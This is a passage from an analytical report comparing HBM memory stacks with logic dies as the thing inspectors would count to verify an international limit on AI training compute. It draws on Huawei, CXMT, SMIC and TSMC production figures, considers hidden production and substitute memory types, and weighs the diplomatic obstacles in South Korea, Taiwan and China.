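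The highest forecast now looks much too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume and that CXMT had started only a trial run of HBM3E. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported on 29 October that the company planned to begin production although only 20 to 30% of its output worked. According to Tom's Hardware, the figure for SK hynix is about 70%, and CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 in tests.

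According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, the chip designers T-Head (part of Alibaba) and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027. CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even then, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the chips it produced would have only about 1% of the combined computing speed of Nvidia's.

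A low success rate would be a serious problem for a business, but less of one for a government that wanted only a few thousand stacks. At a 25% success rate, each working stack takes 2.8 times as many wafers as at 70%. Inspectors therefore can't dismiss a producer because it is uncompetitive. An agreement that covered only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would leave out a growing source of HBM.

The origin of some Chinese memory is already unclear. Huawei announced two HBM designs of its own in 2025 but has not said who makes them. In March 2026 it launched a card with its Ascend 950PR chip and 112 gigabytes of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware.

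Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is probably not HBM. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR also has half the bandwidth of the 910C, although both have up to 128 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI suggests the memory is closer to LPDDR, the type used in phones and thin laptops. CXMT was already producing LPDDR in quantity. The bandwidth and the timing fit this explanation, but someone would have to take a chip apart to be sure.

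Inspectors could use the American definition to classify such memory, whatever its maker calls it. The 950PR's memory delivers 1,600 gigabytes per second, so it would count as HBM only if it occupied less than 800 square millimetres.

### Could an ordinary DRAM plant hide an HBM line?

A hidden production line would need very few wafers, whereas CXMT's three working plants each produce around 100,000 a month. The table assumes stacks of eight 24-gigabit dies, 580 dies per wafer and a success rate of 25%. The larger project uses Ascend 950DTs, which each have four stacks and about half the speed of an H100.

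| Hidden project | Stacks | Wafers | Share of CXMT's yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the example model during training | 670 | 37 | 0.001% |
| Have 10,000 H100-equivalents | 79,000 | 4,400 | 0.1% |

The actual number of wafers would be somewhat higher for each project, because 580 is the most dies that could fit on a wafer. Even so, comparing the number of wafers started with the amount of ordinary DRAM sold wouldn't reveal either project, because normal losses are much larger than the number of wafers either would use. Satellite images wouldn't help either, because the plant already has a legitimate purpose.

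Inspectors inside the plant would have a better chance of detecting HBM production. The vertical wires give HBM dies a different layout from ordinary DRAM, and inspectors should be able to see the difference by examining a sample wafer under a microscope. The tools for etching and filling the holes for these wires are also distinctive. The December rule restricts etching tools that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at high speed and with little variation. The bureau believes that advanced packaging needs such holes and that older processes do not.

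However, a maker could send its wafers elsewhere for these steps. Patel and Kourabi's group reports that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to form the vertical wires and stack the dies. Inspectors would have to visit packaging companies like these as well as the memory plants.

Some of the equipment for making HBM also has other uses. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, already bonds wafers together for its ordinary products. Export controls have large gaps, so they don't produce a complete record of who owns the tools. Epoch AI lists etching tools from the American company Lam Research as restricted but those from Japan's Tokyo Electron as unrestricted, and finds few or no restrictions on thinning and bonding equipment.

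The rule does close one loophole for plants with older technology. It treats DRAM as advanced if it has more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, and it calculates a stack's density by dividing its total capacity by the area it covers. A 24-gigabyte (192-gigabit) stack covering 121 square millimetres has about 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre, so stacking older dies is enough to bring a plant under the controls.

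CXMT's new Shanghai plant will reportedly have HBM lines next to lines for ordinary server, PC and car memory. Inspectors would have a reason to be in the building, but they would need access to all the lines, not just those declared for HBM.

### Accelerators without HBM

The main alternatives to HBM are LPDDR, GDDR (used in graphics cards) and SRAM (a very fast memory on the logic die). The table compares chips that use each type with the H100, using the makers' published figures for the two SRAM chips. The last column shows how many of each chip would be needed to hold the example's 16-terabyte training state.

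| Chip | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips to hold the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 | 3.35 | 200 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | GDDR7 | 96 | 1.6 | 167 |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 128 | 1.6 | 125 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 | 21,000 | 364 |
| Groq's first-generation chip | SRAM | 0.23 | 80 | About 70,000 |

GDDR and LPDDR chips can match the H100's memory capacity, but they have half its bandwidth. Patel and colleagues call both types unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, and for running models on a large scale. This is plausible because generating text depends on bandwidth, but they don't support it with a test.

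Pretraining should suffer much less. The Ascend 950PR performs about 1 quadrillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, half the speed of an H100. Its memory is also about half as fast, so it needs to process about 310 tokens at a time to run at full speed, compared with about 300 for the H100. Both numbers are far below the millions of tokens in a pretraining batch.

There is little evidence of large-scale training on either type. For GDDR, the nearest example in the offloading research is a 123-billion-parameter model that Yang and Wen fine-tuned on a single gaming graphics card. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a trained model reads a prompt, which needs less bandwidth than writing the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, training accelerators still need HBM, while those for running models can use LPDDR.

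Other problems could matter more than memory. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. The Ascend chips of that period had HBM, so a lack of it can't explain the failure. Epoch AI describes Huawei's software as far less mature than Nvidia's.

SRAM has the opposite weakness, with very high bandwidth but little capacity. Cerebras, whose chip is the size of a whole wafer, therefore keeps the weights in separate memory units and streams them to the chip, much as offloading does. In 2023 it published language models with up to 13 billion parameters that it had trained on its own machines, so training without HBM is possible at that scale. Groq's chip is made for running models, and it is an unlikely choice for training a large one because holding the training state would take so many chips.

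Further in the future, a state could bond DRAM directly onto the processor. The memory company PieceMakers is pursuing this for running models, and Epoch AI describes similar long-term plans at Nvidia and Huawei. HBM can be counted before packaging because it exists as a separate, finished stack. Memory bonded directly onto the processor might never exist in that form, so if the design became common, this count might no longer be possible.

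Even a perfect count of HBM would not reveal accelerators that don't contain it. Inspectors would need another measure for those, such as the number of logic dies or the computing speed of each site.

### Chips already installed

Nvidia had sold about 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China by October 2025, according to a statement by its chief executive that Epoch AI cites. Each has at least 80 gigabytes of HBM, so together they could hold 20,000 copies of the example's training state. 880 H100s, or 0.02% of that number, could train the example in 100 days. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped another 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025.

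If total memory bandwidth kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the chips that existed when a count began would account for about a quarter of it after one year and 6% after two. But they could still train the same models. If an agreement stopped the production of new AI chips, the existing ones would remain nearly all of the world's supply until they wore out.

The makers' old sales records could show how many accelerators to look for and who first bought them. Owners would then have to declare the chips and let inspectors see them. For this task, counting whole accelerators would make more sense than counting the stacks inside them.

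## Is HBM easier to verify than logic chips?

HBM is easier than a logic die to recognise as an AI product, because hardly anyone buys it for anything else. In most other ways it is no easier to verify. A serious weakness of counting HBM is that a state can build accelerators with slower memory, which the count would miss. The best place to count is probably the packaging plant, where the HBM and logic dies are joined.

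No published proposal appears to rank HBM above logic for verifying an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list it alongside logic and packaging, as does *If Anyone Builds It*. The sources that stress HBM most, such as Patel and colleagues and AI Frontiers, are concerned with export controls. Those can tolerate much larger leaks than an agreement on training could.

### The two parts compared

| Criterion | HBM | Logic dies | Easier to verify |
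|---|---|---|---|
| Makers and plants | Three makers, a handful of plants | TSMC makes about 90%, with two or three plants for most AI dies | About equal |
| Output with uses other than AI | Very little | Most of it | HBM |
| Units in one Rubin accelerator | 8 | 2 | Logic, slightly |
| Secret production | Possible inside a DRAM plant | Possible inside an existing plant, very hard in a new one | Logic, slightly |
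| Substitutes | Slower memory, which the count misses | Slower dies, which the count can include | Logic |
| Existing stock | Loose stacks and installed accelerators | Loose dies and installed accelerators | About equal |
| Host governments | Mainly South Korea | Mainly Taiwan | HBM, slightly |

Logic production is at least as concentrated as HBM production. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced logic at about 90%, while the largest HBM maker, SK hynix, has a little over half of the HBM market. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. That will change as designers adopt newer processes, such as the three-nanometre process used for Nvidia's Rubin.

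The biggest difference is that factories making advanced logic mostly produce chips for products other than AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which buy nearly all HBM, used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025, or about 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers produced. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Inspectors would have to make sure that those other 3 million or so wafers contained no undeclared AI dies.

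Inspectors could distinguish some AI chips from other logic chips by eye. An AI die can be as large as 850 square millimetres, whereas the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip, measures 137. If Anyone Builds It adds that AI chips have specialised components for multiplying tables of numbers, which a closer examination should reveal. But size alone isn't a reliable test, because designers can divide the logic among smaller dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400.

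Inspectors would also need to know who each die is really for. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Inspectors at TSMC could have counted all of those dies and still recorded the wrong customer.

Accelerators contain fewer logic dies than HBM stacks, so a register of logic dies would be shorter. If the year's 104 million stacks in the earlier example all went into Rubins, the 13 million accelerators would contain 26 million logic dies. But a thief would also need to take less. Training the 1-trillion-parameter model in the example in 100 days takes 390 B300s, which contain 780 logic dies and 3,120 stacks. The logic dies could come from as few as 10 wafers, but the memory dies would take at least 65.

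HBM and logic chips are both hard to produce in secret, though for different reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to hold for some years, though that is less likely if smaller clusters of simpler chips become dangerous.

A hidden production run inside a known factory is more realistic. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. To estimate how many dies from each wafer work, one can borrow an assumption that Epoch AI uses as an illustration, that 70% of Kirin phone dies have no fatal defect. Larger dies catch more defects:

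share of dies that work = 0.7^(area in square millimetres / 137)

For a 400-square-millimetre Ascend die, the yield is about 35%, so a wafer would provide about 62 good dies. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 640 wafers, or 0.09% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Its HBM would take about 0.1% of CXMT's DRAM output. Both shares are too small to detect by comparing wafer totals with sales.

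### Would controlling one part be enough?

An accelerator with HBM needs both parts, so the scarcer one limits production:

accelerators made = the smaller of (usable logic dies / dies per chip) and (usable stacks / stacks per chip)

The same formula works for hidden accelerators if it includes only the parts that inspectors have lost track of. Suppose that a year's production is enough for 13 million Rubins, and that a violator diverts 1% of the logic dies but only 0.1% of the stacks:

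| Part | Diverted | Needed per accelerator | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 260,000 | 2 | 130,000 accelerators |
| HBM stacks | 104,000 | 8 | 13,000 accelerators |

The violator can build 13,000 accelerators and has 234,000 logic dies left over. Inspectors therefore need an accurate count of only one part, which doesn't have to be the one that is scarce on the market. A market shortage helps them indirectly, since buyers are less likely to leave a scarce part in a warehouse.

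A second count of equal accuracy doesn't lower the maximum number of accelerators a violator could build. If 1% of both parts could go missing, that maximum is still 130,000. But the second count gives inspectors another chance to notice a diversion. If each count has a 50% chance of missing it, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 25% of the time.

The argument fails if the violator already has a stockpile of the controlled part or can use something else in its place. A stockpile of a million uncounted HBM stacks would be enough for another 125,000 Rubins, however accurate the count of new stacks. With a substitute for HBM, only the supply of logic dies and of the substitute limits production.

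Market shortages are a poor basis for a long-term agreement because the component in shortest supply changes. Epoch AI finds that packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and that HBM became the main bottleneck during 2025. It expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years. IFP, an American policy research group, reports that suppliers of packaging, HBM and advanced logic were all heavily oversubscribed in 2026, with some customers offering double the usual price.

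### Huawei's logic dies and HBM stacks

Huawei is a useful test because American export controls have restricted its access to both HBM and logic chips, and it stockpiled both. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis, where they work, had earlier estimated that the same number of dies was enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and about 1.05 million 910Cs, which is consistent with one die per 910B and two per 910C.

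Each die needs four HBM stacks, since a 910B has four stacks and a 910C has eight. The TSMC dies would therefore have used 11.6 million stacks, slightly more than the estimated 10.4 million in Huawei's stockpile. HBM became clearly scarcer than dies only as SMIC added more dies.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast how many Ascend chips Huawei could make with the HBM it had, and how many it could make if there were enough HBM for every logic die:

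| Year | With available HBM | With HBM for every die |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 805,000 | 1,175,000 |
| 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Over 5 million |

The 2026 forecast counts only the 2 million stacks they expected from CXMT, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. They also point out that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not for more access to TSMC or to better chip-printing machines. This suggests that China needs HBM more, although the request may also reflect what China thought it could get.

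The figure of 5 million looks too high. Making that many chips would take 10 million dies, and at the defect rate assumed above, only about 19 of the large 910C dies on each wafer would work. Huawei would need about three-quarters of SMIC's advanced wafers for the year. It is unlikely to get them, because the same wafers are also needed for its phones and by Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, according to Tom's Hardware.

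HBM could be the bottleneck even if SMIC made far fewer dies than that. Using all of CXMT's 2 million stacks would take only 500,000 dies, which SMIC could make with about 4% of its advanced wafers. SMIC would still have enough wafers if its defect rate were several times worse.

Some reports blame logic production instead. A Russian news item, *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026), attributes Huawei's failure to meet demand in China to SMIC's limited capacity. It gives no figures and doesn't discuss memory. Tom's Hardware quotes a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology. Such a delay would slow any increase in production, even if HBM were plentiful.

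Huawei's plans also seem to have been modest. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company intended to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies per chip, that is 800,000 chips. We can't tell from this plan whether dies or memory were scarcer, because a company that expects to run short of memory has no reason to order dies it can't use.

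Recent price rises are similarly ambiguous. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, links them to the cost of HBM and reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50% within two months. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports a 60% increase and says Huawei cited tight component supply, without naming a component.

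HBM is probably the tighter limit on Huawei's HBM-based chips in 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is making 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about five times what Patel and colleagues expected from domestic HBM alone, and that half of them have no HBM. The next table shows the total dies and stacks in the finished chips, calculated from the number in each chip type.

| Chip and source of memory | Chips | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
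|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 860,000 | 3.4 million |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 480,000 | 1.0 million |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 160,000 | 0.3 million |
| 950PR, other memory | 750,000 | 1.5 million | None |
| Total | 1.5 million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |

A perfect count of HBM would have missed 750,000 accelerators that a perfect count of logic dies would have included. Those accelerators had about 43% of the total computing speed.

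Huawei designed the 950PR around other memory largely because HBM was hard to get. Tight control of HBM therefore encourages designers to avoid it, which makes counting HBM less useful. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that it will repeat the 950PR's approach, but warns that a severe shortage could change those plans.

### What logic dies can do for inspectors

Logic dies do the arithmetic, and agreements on training set their limits in FLOP. If inspectors know the speed of every logic die a state has, they can calculate the most training it could do in a given time. They can't calculate this from the amount of HBM the state has.

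Logic chips have substitutes too, but they are easier to account for. A violator could replace 880 H100s with about 1,760 Ascend chips that are half as fast. Inspectors who counted the logic dies and weighted each by its speed would get the same total. Gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors are harder to handle this way because people own so many of them, so an agreement would have to set a minimum speed for the chips it counts.

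Designers can also build security features into a logic die. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington research centre, describes three:

- For a location check, the chip answers a signal from a server whose position is known. The time it takes to answer limits how far away it can be, so the check could show that a chip is not in a particular country.
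- An offline licence permits a certain amount of computation. The chip slows down or stops once it has used up the licence.
- A bandwidth limit lets a chip exchange data quickly with only a small number of others, so that an owner can't combine many of them to train a large model.

Article VII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would allow limits on a chip's FLOP/s, memory bandwidth or arithmetic precision, to separate permitted uses from training. Such limits require circuits that control what the chip does. The circuits could be in the logic die or in a separate security processor beside it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could add such a processor to existing chips.

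A memory stack can do little to help with verification, because it mainly stores data and returns it on request. This could change if base dies become more capable. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia is developing custom base dies that take over some of the work of controlling the memory. Such a base die might one day check which processor it is connected to, but this is speculation.

The argument that logic chips are easier to verify shouldn't rely too heavily on their security features yet. CNAS writes that existing features need significant hardening against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and a state breaking an agreement would be such an attacker. Until these features are reliable, inspectors would have to count logic dies in person, much as they would count HBM stacks.

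### Counting at the packaging plant

Advanced packaging has much of what makes HBM and logic chips attractive to count. Like HBM, it serves AI almost exclusively, and one company dominates it, as with logic chips. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging method at a comparable scale or success rate.

Verifiers would also have less material to watch. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC packaged 580,000 to 625,000 wafers' worth of chips for the 2025 generation of products, less than a fifth of the number of advanced logic wafers. Its estimates of the share that went to the four large AI designers range from 80–85% to more than 90%.

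Inspectors can also check the other counts against the number of finished packages. If 1,000 Rubins leave the plant, it must have used 2,000 logic dies and 8,000 stacks, plus any that were scrapped. TSMC makes the logic dies itself, so it holds the records for both making and using them. The stacks come from other companies, which keep independent delivery records. To hide a batch of accelerators, a dishonest plant would need to explain the missing logic dies and stacks, or have help from a memory maker. HBM may be more useful to inspectors for this cross-check than as a separate count.

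A count at TSMC would miss parts diverted before arrival and packaged elsewhere. China is well placed to package diverted parts because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of packaging experience. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese packaging plants as well.

The HBM count would also miss accelerators with GDDR memory. GDDR chips can sit on an ordinary circuit board, so they don't need the fine wiring that HBM requires. The packaging count would miss these accelerators too, and only a count of logic dies would include them.

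Most advanced packaging will probably stay in Taiwan. I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore’s Law Slows* quotes an analyst at DigiTimes who expects Taiwan's share to still be near 70% in 2030, despite growing competition from Intel, Samsung and new suppliers in the United States and China. The analyst says Taiwan's share was already 90% in 2024 if the assembly of HBM stacks is excluded, since that takes place mostly in South Korea.

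### South Korea, Taiwan and China

South Korea would be the most important host for inspectors counting HBM. Its companies SK hynix and Samsung together have nearly 80% of the market, according to Li, Anderson and colleagues in *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a paper from a student policy programme. They describe South Korea as dependent on the United States for security and on China for much of its trade, and as trying to avoid choosing between them.

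American policy has made this harder. In August 2025, the United States withdrew permissions that had let Samsung and SK hynix bring American equipment to their plants in China. Li and colleagues argue that South Korean cooperation will erode if Washington relies on pressure and keeps changing the rules. They recommend predictable policies and shared investment instead.

Their argument concerns export controls aimed at China. South Korea might find it easier to accept an agreement that China had also signed, because admitting inspectors would no longer mean taking sides. The government would still have to persuade two of the country's largest companies to show outsiders how their most valuable production lines work, and would probably want guarantees that the information wouldn't reach competitors.

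Taiwan would be the main host for inspections of logic and packaging. China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state and would be unlikely to sign an agreement that treated it as one, so negotiators would need some other arrangement for inspecting TSMC. This diplomatic problem is the main reason to prefer HBM on this criterion. However, most HBM still goes to Taiwan for packaging, so counting stacks would only postpone the problem.

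Counting either type of chip would require inspections in China, at CXMT for HBM and at SMIC for logic dies. Inspectors would also have to look at Huawei's own suppliers, since Patel and colleagues report that Huawei is building chip factories through a growing network of shell companies. Some reports suggest that these factories could together produce more than SMIC.

The factories may matter more in the long run than the parts that inspectors count in them. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a state could join an agreement, build its own AI chip industry and then withdraw. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The draft therefore presumes approval for sales of chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment.
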